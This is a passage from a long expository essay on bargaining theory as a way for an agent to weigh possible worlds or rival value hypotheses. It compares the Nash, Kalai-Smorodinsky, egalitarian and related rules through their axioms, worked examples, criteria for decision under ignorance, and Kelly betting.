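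The CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive, shows the problem in games where players can pay each other. Suppose Bob can choose between three actions, worth (0, 41), (60, 30) and (−100, 40) in dollars to Alice and Bob respectively. The best total is 90. The CoCo value gives each player half of this, 45, then adjusts for how they would do if each tried to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. Bob could finish 140 ahead by choosing the action that costs Alice 100, so the adjustment moves half of that lead, 70, from Alice to Bob. Bob ends with 115 and Alice with −25, although she would have had 0 if Bob had just chosen the action worth most to him.

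The ROSE value is meant to remove this reward. In a game like this one, where only Bob acts and Alice can only pay him, it gives Bob the 41 he could get by pleasing himself and leaves Alice the other 49. The harmful action doesn't affect the split. In more general games, there can be several ROSE points, and some conditional threats still work.

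## Independence of irrelevant alternatives or monotonicity

An agent whose parties share no unit of value has to choose mainly between the Nash and KS rules, which give (6, 4) and (7.38, 3.08) in the running example. Neither formula is obviously better, so economists compare the rules by the axioms they satisfy, which are general requirements on how a rule behaves across all problems. Each rule is the only one that satisfies its own list of four axioms, though for KS this holds only with two parties. The two lists share three axioms.

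Nash's remaining axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that removing options the rule did not choose doesn't change its choice. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with a form of monotonicity, the idea that adding options doesn't make a party worse off. No rule that satisfies the other three axioms can satisfy both of these, though each sounds harmless.

### Two theorems that differ in one axiom

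The shared axioms are Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. Symmetry requires equal utilities whenever swapping the two parties leaves the problem unchanged. Nash took it to express equal bargaining skill. For possible worlds, it is reasonable when the agent has no reason to favor one world over the other, for instance because they are equally likely.

Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence" for IIA, because critics dispute whether the removed alternatives are irrelevant. IIA is also easy to confuse with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is about mixing the same third lottery into two options.

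Nash's theorem says that any rule with the three shared axioms and IIA must be the Nash rule. In the running example, the proof goes like this:

1. Rescale the utilities as before, so that the Nash point becomes (1, 1) and the policies are worth (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.25). By scale invariance, this doesn't affect which policy the rule chooses.
2. Note that no feasible point has utilities adding up to more than 2. This follows from Shapley's result, since the Nash point is also the utilitarian choice on this scale.
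3. Enclose the feasible set in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so a rule with symmetry and Pareto optimality must choose (1, 1) from it.
4. Apply IIA. The real problem is the triangle with some options removed, and (1, 1) is still available, so the rule must choose (1, 1) here too. In the original units, that is the hedge.

The triangle contains a point worth 8 to B in the original units, but no policy in the example gives B close to that much. So the argument relies mainly on IIA to apply a conclusion about an imaginary menu to the real one.

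The theorem has two variants that suit possible worlds. Kıbrıs explains that without symmetry, the axioms lead to the weighted Nash rules, which an agent needs when its worlds are not equally likely. The axioms don't require the exponents to be the probabilities, so that needs a further argument, such as the one about splitting a world into copies. Roth (1979), in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, mentions his earlier result, which replaces Pareto optimality with the requirement that every party end up strictly above its fallback. An agent that accepts symmetry, scale invariance and IIA, and is unwilling to leave any world without a gain over its fallback, therefore has to use the Nash rule.

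Kalai and Smorodinsky's own axiom was individual monotonicity, under which a party doesn't lose from new options that leave every other party's ideal unchanged. For two parties, restricted monotonicity is enough, under which no party loses from new options that leave the whole ideal point unchanged.

The proof for KS starts from a smaller symmetric problem and works up to the real one:

1. Convert each party's utilities into shares of its ideal, so that the KS point becomes (0.615, 0.615).
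2. Consider only the region with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.615, 0.615) and (0, 1). It is symmetric, so the rule must choose (0.615, 0.615) from it.
3. Restore the missing options. The ideal point is (1, 1) before and after, so monotonicity guarantees each party at least 0.615.
4. Since (0.615, 0.615) is Pareto optimal in the real problem, no other point gives both parties at least that much. The rule must choose it.

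### How each rule fails the other's axiom

Small changes to the menu are enough to show both failures:

| Menu | Nash | KS |
|---|---|---|
| The original three policies | (6, 4) | (7.38, 3.08) |
| Without "specialise for B" | (6, 4) | (8, 2.67) |
| With a new policy worth (12, 3) | (12, 3) | (8.57, 3.57) |
| Without "specialise for A" | (6, 4) | (5, 4.17) |

KS puts no probability on "specialise for B", but deleting that option lowers B's ideal from 5 to 4. B's 3.08 is then 77% of its ideal, while A still gets only 62% of its own. Equalising the shares again raises the probability of specialising for A to 1/3 and leaves B with 2.67, so KS violates IIA. Nash still hedges, because the deletion doesn't change the product of the gains at any remaining point.

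The new policy, worth (12, 3), leaves the ideal point at (12, 5). KS chooses it with probability 3/7 and the hedge otherwise, and both worlds gain. Nash chooses the new policy with certainty, because its product is 36 and the hedge's is 24. World B then falls from 4 to 3 although the agent has only gained options, so Nash violates even restricted monotonicity.

The last row shows the limits of the protection KS gives. Suppose the agent starts with only the hedge and "specialise for B", and later discovers "specialise for A". B's utility under KS drops from 4.17 to 3.08, because the discovery doubles A's ideal from 6 to 12. Individual monotonicity protects A in this case but not B. The Nash solution selects the hedge before and after the discovery, so B loses utility under KS but not under Nash.

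### Strong monotonicity and its price

Strong monotonicity requires that new options never make any party worse off, however they change the ideal point. Kalai showed in 1977 that this requirement leads to the egalitarian rule. The egalitarian point stays at (4.29, 4.29) both when the agent discovers "specialise for A" and when it discovers the policy worth (12, 3).

The proof resembles the one for KS, but without rescaling. It starts with a square whose opposite corners are the fallback (0, 0) and the equal point (4.29, 4.29). Symmetry requires the rule to choose a point with equal gains, and the equal point is the only such point in the square that the parties can't both improve on. The real problem only adds options to the square, so strong monotonicity guarantees each party at least 4.29, and the equal point is the only feasible point that gives both parties that much.

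The egalitarian solution violates scale invariance, since its choice depends on the units of each party's utility. Without the symmetry axiom, Kalai's result leads to the weighted egalitarian rules, also called proportional rules, which fix the ratio of the parties' gains. Choosing that ratio amounts to choosing an exchange rate between their utilities.

Strong monotonicity also rules out a tie-break that makes the egalitarian rule choose (9, 3) over (3, 3). Suppose a rule chose (9, 3), and the agent then discovered a policy worth (3.1, 3.1). This is now the equal point and is Pareto optimal, so by the argument above the rule must choose it, and A falls from 9 to 3.1. To guarantee that no discovery hurts A, the rule has to choose (3, 3) from the start, even though (9, 3) is better for A and no worse for anyone else.

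These trade-offs arise only when the agent wants symmetry, meaning that it treats worlds alike. Kıbrıs points out that the dictatorial rule, which always gives one chosen party as much as possible and leaves the others at their fallbacks, satisfies IIA, strong monotonicity and scale invariance. If the agent always serves A, it chooses (12, 0) here, and changing the menu affects its choice only if the best outcome for A changes.

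Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, used a richer model of cooperation in which subgroups of the parties could make their own agreements. Given some other weak axioms, egalitarian solutions were still the only monotonic ones, and they still required comparing utilities between parties.

### What the axioms are worth between worlds

Nash defended IIA by imagining two people who agree on which bargain is fair, given a large set of possibilities. They should be willing to promise not to pursue anything outside some smaller set that contains this bargain. After the promise they face the smaller problem, and they have no reason to change their minds about which bargain is fair.

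The argument is simpler for a single agent. Suppose the farmer's KS lottery never specialises for B, and the farmer then learns that the seed needed to specialise for B is out of stock. Under KS, this news raises the probability of specialising for A from 23% to 33%, although the farmer was never going to buy that seed and the other policies are worth the same as before. A seller who wanted the farmer to specialise for A could make that more likely by hiding the seed for B.

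IIA also saves work, because no agent has a complete list of its options. An agent that uses the Nash solution can leave out any policy it would reject anyway. If it uses the KS solution, it must find the best policies for each world, even if it would never adopt them, because those policies determine the ideal point.

The usual objection to IIA, as Nakamura puts it, is that it requires the same choice even when a smaller feasible set greatly changes the balance of bargaining power. If A and B were people, deleting "specialise for B" would deprive B's negotiator of the outcome worth 5, and B might have to settle for less. The philosopher David Gauthier argued against IIA in *Bargaining and Justice* (1985). He also rejected the economist Frederik Zeuthen's model of the haggling behind the Nash solution, in which the party less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession.

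This objection has little force when the rule aggregates across possible worlds, because worlds don't negotiate and so there is no balance of power for the rule to reflect. Nakamura accepts a similar limit, writing that if the agent already has a welfare function for judging outcomes, the criticism of IIA loses its validity and scale invariance becomes the questionable axiom. A farmer with one utility function for wet and dry seasons is such an agent.

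When the parties are rival hypotheses about value, part of the objection survives in another form. Without a common unit, the ideal point can set the scale for each party's value, and changing it then changes how much B's 3.08 represents. It would be odd, though, for the importance of a moral theory's claims to depend on which options happen to be available. The agent could fix the scale once, using the ideal point (12, 5), and keep it when the options change. This turns KS into a proportional rule with a ratio of 12 to 5, so deleting "specialise for B" leaves the choice at (7.38, 3.08). But this rule can waste value. If the agent loses "specialise for A" instead, equal shares of the fixed ideals give (6, 2.5), even though hedging gives (6, 4). An agent that hedges anyway avoids the waste, but then B gets less when "specialise for A" becomes available again.

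Monotonicity is clearly useful when someone represents each world. Suppose an agent relies on two advisers to search for policies, one responsible for A and the other for B. Under Nash, B's adviser gains by hiding the policy worth (12, 3). Under KS, the same adviser gains by reporting it, but would still prefer to hide "specialise for A". Only strong monotonicity removes every incentive to hide policies. An agent that does its own searching doesn't have this problem.

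Monotonicity is much harder to defend as a requirement of rational choice, because expected utility maximisation violates it. At even odds, the agent in the running example specialises for A. If it discovers a policy worth (9, 4), switching raises its expected utility from 6 to 6.5, and A loses 3 even though the ideal point stays the same. Hardly anyone would call that a mistake. Nash's switch to (12, 3) has the same explanation. Before the discovery, giving A another 6 units made B lose 4, and afterwards it makes B lose only 1.

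Ties aside, expected utility maximisation satisfies IIA, as does any method that scores each policy by a fixed standard and picks the highest. So someone who departs from expected utility only because the probabilities or the units are unreliable has a reason to keep IIA but no obvious reason to add monotonicity. The case for monotonicity has to rest on the idea that each world has its own claim, which a discovery should not diminish.

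*Intertemporal Choice* (Baqaee, 2010) applies the methods of bargaining theory to the different periods in a single decision-maker's plan. Four simple axioms imply that the decision-maker should maximise a weighted geometric average of the utilities in each period, rather than the weighted arithmetic average that economists normally use. With two equally weighted periods, a plan worth 9 now and 1 later has an arithmetic average of 5 and a geometric average of 3. A plan worth 4 in both periods has an average of 4 by either measure, so the geometric average favours the steady plan.

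Like possible worlds, the periods of a life have no bargaining power over each other, so Baqaee's result shows that the formula can make sense without actual bargaining. The analogy is imperfect because someone who saves nothing for old age will probably live through the consequences, while an agent that neglects world B may never have been in B.

### Rules between Nash and KS

An agent undecided between the two axioms can weaken IIA instead of dropping it. Nakamura applies IIA only when the parties' highest achievable utilities (their ideals) are equal before and after options are removed. Combined with scale invariance, this covers removals that lower every party's ideal by the same proportion or leave every ideal unchanged. Deleting "specialise for B" lowers B's ideal by 20% and leaves A's unchanged, so the KS choice can change without violating weak IIA.

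Nakamura identifies all the rules that satisfy weak IIA, scale invariance, equal treatment of the parties, continuity and a mild form of Pareto optimality. In the simplest of them, the agent allows a range of weights for the parties. It scores each outcome by the weighted product of the shares, using the weights in the range that make it lowest, and picks the highest-scoring outcome. If the range contains only equal weights, this is the Nash rule. If it contains all possible weights, the product is lowest when all the weight is on the party with the smallest share, so the rule is KS. The full family is larger because its rules can also penalise some weights without excluding them and can take the best score from several ranges.

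Suppose A's weight can be anything from 40% to 60%. Near the hedge, A has the smaller share, so the lowest score comes from giving A a weight of 60%. The best option is to specialise for A with probability 20% and otherwise hedge, which gives (7.2, 3.2). Narrowing the range moves the choice back towards (6, 4), and widening it to about 38–62% moves the choice to KS. If we read the weights as probabilities, the width of the range shows how unsure the agent is of its even odds.

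In one application, Nakamura considers parties whose stocks of goods multiply by a fixed factor each period. He requires that the choice not depend on whether the agent compares outcomes after one period or after several. Each range then either fully admits a weight or excludes it, as in the example, with no partial penalties.

He also has a version for comparable utilities. It restores full IIA and replaces scale invariance with homogeneity, which requires only that the choice stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same number. The rules have the same form but use raw gains instead of shares. Allowing all weights now produces the egalitarian rule, and allowing only equal weights still produces the Nash rule.

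Other axioms single out the Nash solution without IIA. In *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025), Rachmilevitch takes the CoCo value's decomposition of a game into cooperative and competitive parts and adapts it to bargaining solutions. He proves that Nash is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies an axiom based on this decomposition. This may help someone who rejects IIA in negotiations between people, but it is less clear why an agent should care about a competitive component when the parties are possible worlds, which don't compete.

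*Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* (2019), also by Rachmilevitch, proposes a condition that is closer to a replacement for monotonicity. When the feasible set grows, if either the smallest utility or the total falls, the other must rise. Nash's switch from (6, 4) to (12, 3) passes this test, because B's utility, the smaller of the two, falls from 4 to 3 but the total rises from 10 to 15. With two parties, this condition and some standard axioms characterise the Nash solution.

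### Three or more worlds

Nash's theorem extends to any number of parties, but the theorem for KS fails for three or more. Roth proved that no rule for three or more parties satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together.

Take three worlds, A, B and C, with a fallback of zero and two policies worth (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Both policies are ideal for C, so every Pareto-optimal choice gives C its full 1. Now the agent discovers a third policy, worth (1, 1, 0). The ideal point is still (1, 1, 1), but the problem is now symmetric and the three utilities can add up to at most 2, so a symmetric and Pareto-optimal rule must give each world 2/3. C loses a third of its utility, but I find it hard to see this as unfair, since C did well before only because both known policies happened to suit it.

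The original form of KS does worse with the first two policies. It chooses the fallback, (0, 0, 0), because no other feasible point lies on the line from the fallback to the ideal point, even though a coin toss between the policies gives (0.5, 0.5, 1). If the agent can throw utility away, KS chooses (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which still wastes half of C's utility. The egalitarian rule chooses the same point if it requires equal gains, and this waste is what keeps it monotonic when the third policy is added.

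Maximising the smallest share without requiring equal shares gives the coin toss. In other problems this can leave ties, which the agent can break by applying leximin to the shares. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, showed that a unique rule of this kind satisfies a revised list of axioms. The list keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but requires IIA only when the ideal point doesn't change and monotonicity only between problems that count as comparable. An agent with many worlds that wants to use KS should use this version.

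Under this rule, a tiny change in one option can produce a big change in the choice, a drawback Nakamura notes for problems without lotteries. Suppose two parties have three options, with shares of (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.5). The smallest share is 0.5 in both the second and third options, so the tie-break selects (0.5, 1). If the third option improves to (0.6, 0.501), the rule switches to it, and the second party's share falls by almost half.

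The Nash solution also gives a weaker guarantee when there are more than two parties. Every rule that maximises a symmetric and strictly concave welfare function satisfies Rachmilevitch's condition on the smallest utility and the total for two parties, but violates it for three or more. For example, suppose the only policy is worth (20, 20, 90) to three equally likely worlds, and the agent then discovers one worth (19, 40, 65). Under the Nash solution, the agent switches to the new policy because the product of the utilities rises from 36,000 to 49,400. But the smallest utility falls from 20 to 19 and the total falls from 130 to 124, so an egalitarian and a utilitarian would both have kept the old policy.

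### The rules and their axioms

The table below is for two parties. It ignores ties and assumes that the agent can throw utility away. "Weakly" means that the rule never chooses an outcome if another is better for both parties, but may pass up a gain for one that wouldn't hurt the other. Relative utilitarianism fails IIA because its scales depend on the ideal point. It chooses (6, 4) from a menu of (12, 1), (6, 4) and (0, 5), but switches to (12, 1) if a policy worth (0, 10) is added. Making a better policy for B available therefore reduces B's utility from 4 to 1.

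| Rule | Pareto optimal | Symmetric | Scale invariant | IIA | Restricted monotonicity | Strong monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| KS | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Egalitarian | weakly | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Relative utilitarian | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Always serve one chosen world | weakly | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

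## How each rule treats risk and ignorance

The axioms describe how a rule responds when the set of options changes, but they don't directly describe how cautious the rule is. "Risk aversion" can mean two things here. A rule is risk-averse if it gives up expected value to keep one world from doing badly. A party is risk-averse if its utility function is concave, so it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. An agent can apply a very cautious rule to parties that don't mind gambles, or maximise expected utility on behalf of parties that strongly dislike them.

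### From the sum to the minimum

One formula covers the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules. Let gᵢ be party i's gain over the fallback, and let α, a number from zero upwards, be the rule's aversion to unequal gains. The rule then maximises the power mean

(Σ pᵢ gᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The rule ranks giving every world the power mean as equally good as the unequal gains. If two equally likely worlds gain 16 and 4, the power mean is 10 at an aversion of 0, 9 at 0.5, 8 at 1 and 6.4 at 2, and it approaches 4 as the aversion grows.

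At α = 0 the formula is the expected gain, so the rule is utilitarian. At α = 1 the exponent 1/(1 − α) is undefined, so we take the limit. When ε = 1 − α is small, g^ε is roughly 1 + ε log g, and the weighted sum is roughly 1 + ε Σ pᵢ log gᵢ. Raising this to the power 1/ε and letting ε go to 0 gives exp(Σ pᵢ log gᵢ) = Π gᵢ^pᵢ. This is the weighted Nash product, so the Nash rule maximises the expected logarithm of the gain.

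As α grows, the rule approaches the egalitarian rule, which ignores the probabilities. We can show this by factoring out the smallest gain, m. The other terms become powers of gᵢ/m with a large negative exponent, so they shrink to zero. This leaves m times p^(1/(1−α)), where p is the probability of the worst-off world. The second factor tends to 1, so the result tends to m.

Using shares instead of gains produces relative utilitarianism at 0, Nash at 1 and KS in the limit. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) discusses the power-mean family under the name α-fairness and remarks that KS apparently has no similar generalisation with an adjustable trade-off. The power mean of the shares seems to provide one. In the running example, with even odds, the two versions choose:

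| Aversion α | Using gains | Using shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (12, 0) | (6, 4) |
| 0.5 | (7.20, 3.20) | (6, 4) |
| 1 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| 2 | (6, 4) | (6.70, 3.53) |
| 10 | (4.99, 4.17) | (7.25, 3.17) |
| No limit | (4.29, 4.29) | (7.38, 3.08) |

More aversion helps B in the middle column and A in the right-hand one. So an agent told to be more cautious can't tell which world it should protect until it decides whether "doing badly" means a small gain or a small fraction of the possible gain.

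The columns match at α = 1 because the Nash rule is scale invariant. At other values, doubling B's numbers multiplies B's term in the sum by 2^(1−α), which in effect gives B more weight when α is below 1 and less when it is above 1. This is why Cookie Monster dominates the outcome under the utilitarian rule and Oscar the Grouch dominates it under the egalitarian rule.

An agent may not need to know its aversion α precisely. With raw gains, the hedge is the best choice for every α from 1 to about 4.4, because the frontier has a corner at the hedge.

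All these rules average over the agent's own coin tosses within each world before applying the power, so any aversion above zero can make the agent strictly prefer a lottery. Peitler instead derives relative utilitarianism from axioms about rational attitudes to risk.

### Criteria for decision under ignorance

Statisticians and economists have a separate list of criteria for agents that can't assign probabilities to states at all. If each state is a party, these criteria correspond to bargaining rules:

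| Criterion | Aim | Bargaining rule | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | highest average utility | utilitarian, equal weights | (12, 0) |
| Wald's maximin | highest worst-case utility | egalitarian | (4.29, 4.29) |
| Competitive ratio | lowest worst-case ratio of the best possible utility to the actual one | KS | (7.38, 3.08) |
| Minimax regret | lowest worst-case shortfall from the best possible utility | equal-loss | (9, 2) |

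Computer scientists use the competitive ratio to judge online algorithms, which have to act before seeing all their input. The KS lottery has a ratio of 1.625 in both worlds, since 12/7.38 and 5/3.08 differ only because of rounding.

The equal-loss rule, which Chun proposed in 1988, chooses the point on the frontier where every party loses the same amount of utility relative to the ideal point (Lahiri 1989, *Egalitarian Departures from the Ideal Point*). In the example, it chooses a fair coin toss between specialising for A and hedging, which gives (9, 2), 3 below the ideal in each world. For two parties, the KS point always lies between the egalitarian and equal-loss points. This is because the line of equal gains through the fallback is parallel to the line of equal losses through the ideal point, and the KS line runs from the fallback to the ideal point.

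*Axiomatizations of the equal-loss and weighted equal-loss bargaining solutions* (2017) derives the two-party rule from Pareto optimality, symmetry, restricted monotonicity and an axiom called concavity. The rule therefore shares KS's monotonicity property, but it needs a common unit. It can also leave a party below its fallback, a defect that Herrero Blanco and Marco Gil point out in *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems* (1992). If specialising for A were worth 40 in A and −4 in B, the equal-loss lottery would leave B at about −2.3.

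#### What each match assumes

All four matches assume that the agent can use lotteries and values each lottery at its expected utility in each state. Without lotteries, maximin and the competitive ratio select the hedge, while Laplace and minimax regret select specialising for A. Specialising for A has a largest regret of 5, compared with 6 for hedging.

Laplace, maximin and minimax regret all need a common unit. To match the egalitarian rule, maximin also needs a fallback with the same utility in every state, because maximin is based on total utility and the egalitarian rule on gains over the fallback. Suppose the agent gets an extra 10 units in B whatever it does, even if it adopts no policy. The egalitarian lottery doesn't change. Under maximin, the agent now specialises for A with probability 0.8 and hedges otherwise, which gives both worlds a total of 10.8 but leaves B only 0.8 above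 its fallback.

The competitive ratio needs a fallback of zero in every state. With the extra 10 units, minimising the ratio gives gains of (9.39, 1.74), while KS still gives (7.38, 3.08). Subtracting the fallback before dividing fixes this. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) does this for a predictive model that has to serve several groups of people. The paper divides each group's reduction in expected loss, relative to a baseline model, by the largest reduction possible for that group. Maximising the smallest of these ratios is the KS rule.

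Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, discuss a less familiar criterion, maximin joy, which corrects maximin in a similar way. It measures utility in each state from the worst outcome on the menu, so it is the egalitarian rule with each party's worst outcome as its fallback. Minimax regret and maximin joy both violate IIA because their reference points depend on the menu. Removing "specialise for B" moves the equal-loss choice from (9, 2) to (9.6, 1.6). Under maximin joy, adding an option that is uniquely worst in some state can change the ranking of the others, as the rat experiment did for Abdullah.

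#### Axioms for ignorance

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, asks which axioms lead to which criterion. The axiom that best expresses ignorance is deletion of repetitious states, under which duplicates of a state shouldn't affect the choice. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showed that this axiom, together with symmetry, weak dominance and a consistent ranking, implies that only an option's best and worst outcomes matter. The earlier argument about duplicates shows why. It makes (12, 0, 0) and (12, 12, 0) equally good, so (12, 5, 0), which lies between them, must be equally good too.

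John Milnor derives maximin by adding convexity, the axiom that a half-and-half mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. By symmetry, (0, 12, 0) and (0, 0, 12) are equally good, and mixing them gives (0, 6, 6). Halving the best outcome therefore doesn't make the option worse. The agent can repeat this halving indefinitely, so by continuity the best outcome doesn't count and only the worst one matters.

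Maskin gets to Laplace from the axiom that adding a state where the agent's choice makes no difference shouldn't change the decision. Suppose we add a third world, C, that gains 1 under every policy. The sum of the gains rises by the same amount for every policy, and the unweighted Nash product is multiplied by 1, so neither rule's choice changes. KS and minimax regret aren't affected either, since C always gets its maximum gain. But the smallest gain can no longer exceed 1, so the egalitarian rule is indifferent between all lotteries that give A and B at least 1 each, though leximin would restore the old choice.

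In Maskin's proof, this axiom and the more routine ones imply that the agent maximises a sum Σ f(uᵢ) for some increasing function f. If the choice must also not depend on the zero or the unit of the common utility scale, f is linear and the result is the Laplace rule. The fallback in a bargaining problem provides a natural zero, so the agent may require only that the unit not matter. Then f can be any increasing power function or the logarithm. Excluding a taste for risk leaves the power-mean family with equal weights and finite aversion. The disagreement between the utilitarian and Nash rules is then about whether the fallback has any special significance.

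Maskin also considers agents that can rank outcomes but can't measure the differences between them. He treats each state of nature as a person and applies a theorem about societies by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers. The axioms lead either to leximin or to its counterpart, which compares the best outcomes first, and a mild axiom of pessimism rules out the counterpart. The theorem still requires outcomes to be ranked across states, so it doesn't apply to rival hypotheses about value that can't be compared even by rank.

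Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, consider an agent whose plan names an action for every set of states it might regard as possible. They prove that minimax regret and the competitive ratio can each generate any plan that maximin can, using a different assignment of values. So an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour can't tell which of the three criteria it uses. But when the utilities are fixed in advance, as they are here, the three criteria give different answers.

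The property behind all three is closure under unions. If the agent takes the same action when the possible states are U and when they are V, it also takes that action when any state in U or V is possible. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate. He will eat an unmarked bar that is either Swiss or American, and also one that is either Swiss or French. Closure under unions means that he will also eat a bar that could be any of the three, however long the list gets. Under Laplace he might stop. If Swiss chocolate is worth 5 to him and any other kind −3, the values of eating the bar add up to 2 when it has two possible origins and −1 when it has three.

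Puppe and Schlag find a gap in the case for maximin. Milnor's axioms assume that the same payoffs are possible in every state. Suppose instead that a firm can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. The symmetry axiom then doesn't apply between the two states, and the axioms allow the firm to consider only the boom. With slightly modified axioms, overlapping payoff ranges are enough to restore the case for maximin, and minimax regret and maximin joy need the same overlap. In the running example, the ranges overlap if A and B share a unit. Without a shared unit, it is meaningless to ask whether the ranges overlap, and of the criteria in the table only the competitive ratio is still usable.

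### Kelly betting and the claims of potential selves

Gamblers know the Nash rule as the Kelly criterion, though it isn't on the list of criteria for ignorance. Garrabrant's essay *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* considers someone with $100 who can bet any part of it at even odds on a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads. The bettor has two potential selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Garrabrant suggests treating each self as owning a share of the money equal to its probability. The heads self bets its $60 on heads and the tails self bets its $40 on tails. The bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads.

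This is also the weighted Nash solution if utility is linear in money and the fallback is having no money. A stake of s leaves 100 + s after heads and 100 − s after tails. Maximising 0.6 log(100 + s) + 0.4 log(100 − s) requires 0.6/(100 + s) = 0.4/(100 − s), so s = 20. A Kelly bet is a stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

| Rule | Stake at even odds | Wealth after (heads, tails) | Stake when a win pays 95 cents per dollar |
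|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $100 | (200, 0) | $100 |
| Weighted Nash | $20 | (120, 80) | $17.89 |
| Egalitarian | $0 | (100, 100) | $0 |
| KS | $0 | (100, 100) | $0 |

The last column shows why the selves need to bargain. If a win pays only 95 cents per dollar and each self bets its own share, the bettor ends up with $117 after heads and $78 after tails. Betting on both sides wastes money on the bookmaker's margin. The Nash stake solves 0.57/(100 + 0.95s) = 0.4/(100 − s), which gives s = 17/0.95, or about $17.89. The heads self still ends up with $117, and the tails self gets $82.11 instead of $78.

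Garrabrant's main argument for proportional ownership is that the total bet doesn't depend on where we draw the boundaries between agents. Suppose a friend, Kelly, also has $100 and thinks tails has a 90% chance, so she bets $80 on tails. Marge has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65% chance and bets $60 on it, which equals the other two's net bet. If everyone instead staked everything on the likelier side, the first two bets would cancel out and Marge would bet $200 on tails.

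Marge's bet still equals the two bettors' combined bet after the coin is tossed. If it lands heads, the first bettor has $120 and Kelly has $20. The first bettor gave heads six times the probability that Kelly did, so Marge's trust in the two also moves to 6 to 1. On the next toss she bets $8 on heads, which is the first bettor's $24 on heads minus Kelly's $16 on tails. Bets between hypotheses thus shift wealth in the same way that Bayesian updating shifts probability.

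The usual argument for Kelly betting concerns repeated bets. Someone who stakes everything on each of ten tosses ends up with $102,400 with probability 0.6% and otherwise with nothing. A Kelly bettor who sees six heads and four tails ends up with about $122. Garrabrant's argument is supposed to apply even to a single toss. On a single toss, the Nash stake yields $104 on average, compared with $120 for betting everything, so the claim that the tails self owns $40 has to justify giving up $16 in expected value.

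The choice of fallback also matters. If the fallback were the $100 the bettor already has, any bet would leave one self with less than that, so the Nash solution would be to stake nothing. The argument therefore works only if the selves own the whole $100 from the start and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

#### Does the rule count caution twice?

People usually value an extra dollar less as they get richer, and expected utility already takes this into account. For many utility functions, applying Nash replaces the resulting caution instead of adding to it. If the utility of wealth w is √w, the stake that maximises expected utility is about $38. The Nash stake is $20, the same as when utility is linear, because log √w is half of log w. More generally, if wealth has utility w^(1−ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1, a rule with aversion α behaves like one with aversion 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − α) applied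 directly to wealth. For Nash, α = 1, so this is 1 whatever the value of ρ.

The objection is stronger when utility is logarithmic. Garrabrant considers a bettor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth plus one dollar. Maximizing expected utility gives a stake of $20.20. The Nash solution takes the logarithm of that utility, which lowers the stake to about $16.70. Garrabrant doubts that anyone has logarithmic utility, since utilities are bounded, and isn't sure about endorsing this extra caution. With it, Marge's bet also no longer matches those of the other two.

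Another reply is that Kelly betting needs no potential selves, because it is just expected utility maximisation for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. That is correct for this bet, so the appeal of the $20 stake is no evidence that potential selves own anything. But the two accounts give different stakes in other cases. Suppose everything is worth twice as much if the coin lands heads. The expected utility maximiser doubles the heads term and stakes $50, while the Nash solution still gives $20, because it counts the doubling as a change of unit. Or suppose each self is guaranteed $50 without a deal. The Nash stake then falls to $10, while maximising expected log wealth still gives $20.

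Diminishing returns to money are enough to explain why someone betting household savings would be cautious. The ownership argument is needed only when value is linear in resources, or when the parties are hypotheses about value with no common unit. It is more persuasive in the second case, because without a common unit the expected total that the Nash solution gives up isn't well defined.

Some gamblers bet only half the Kelly amount. In Garrabrant's account, half of the bettor's wealth belongs to a self that trusts the market and doesn't bet, so the stake is $10. A power-mean rule with α = 2 gives almost the same stake, $10.10. The two stakes diverge over time because Garrabrant's half-Kelly bettor keeps giving the market half the weight even after winning repeatedly.

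### When a party is itself more risk averse

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved that under both Nash and KS, a bargainer who becomes more risk averse does worse against the same opponent. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the candidate country wants a high tariff. Changing its utility from t to √t lowers the tariff from 0.5 to 0.33 under Nash and to 0.38 under KS.

A bargaining rule is risk sensitive if making one party's utility function more concave never harms the other party. *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions* (de Koster, Peters and colleagues, 1983) shows that this holds for every two-party rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance and IIA and leaves nobody below the fallback. This includes Nash with any probability weights. The paper also reports a theorem of Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that any Pareto-optimal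 rule with this property is scale invariant. Changing the unit of one party's utility is a (weakly) concave transformation, and so is changing it back. If one of these changes helped the other party, the reverse change would harm it, so neither can affect it. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules aren't scale invariant, so they can't be risk sensitive. For them, the effect of making a party more risk averse depends on the scale chosen for its new utility function.

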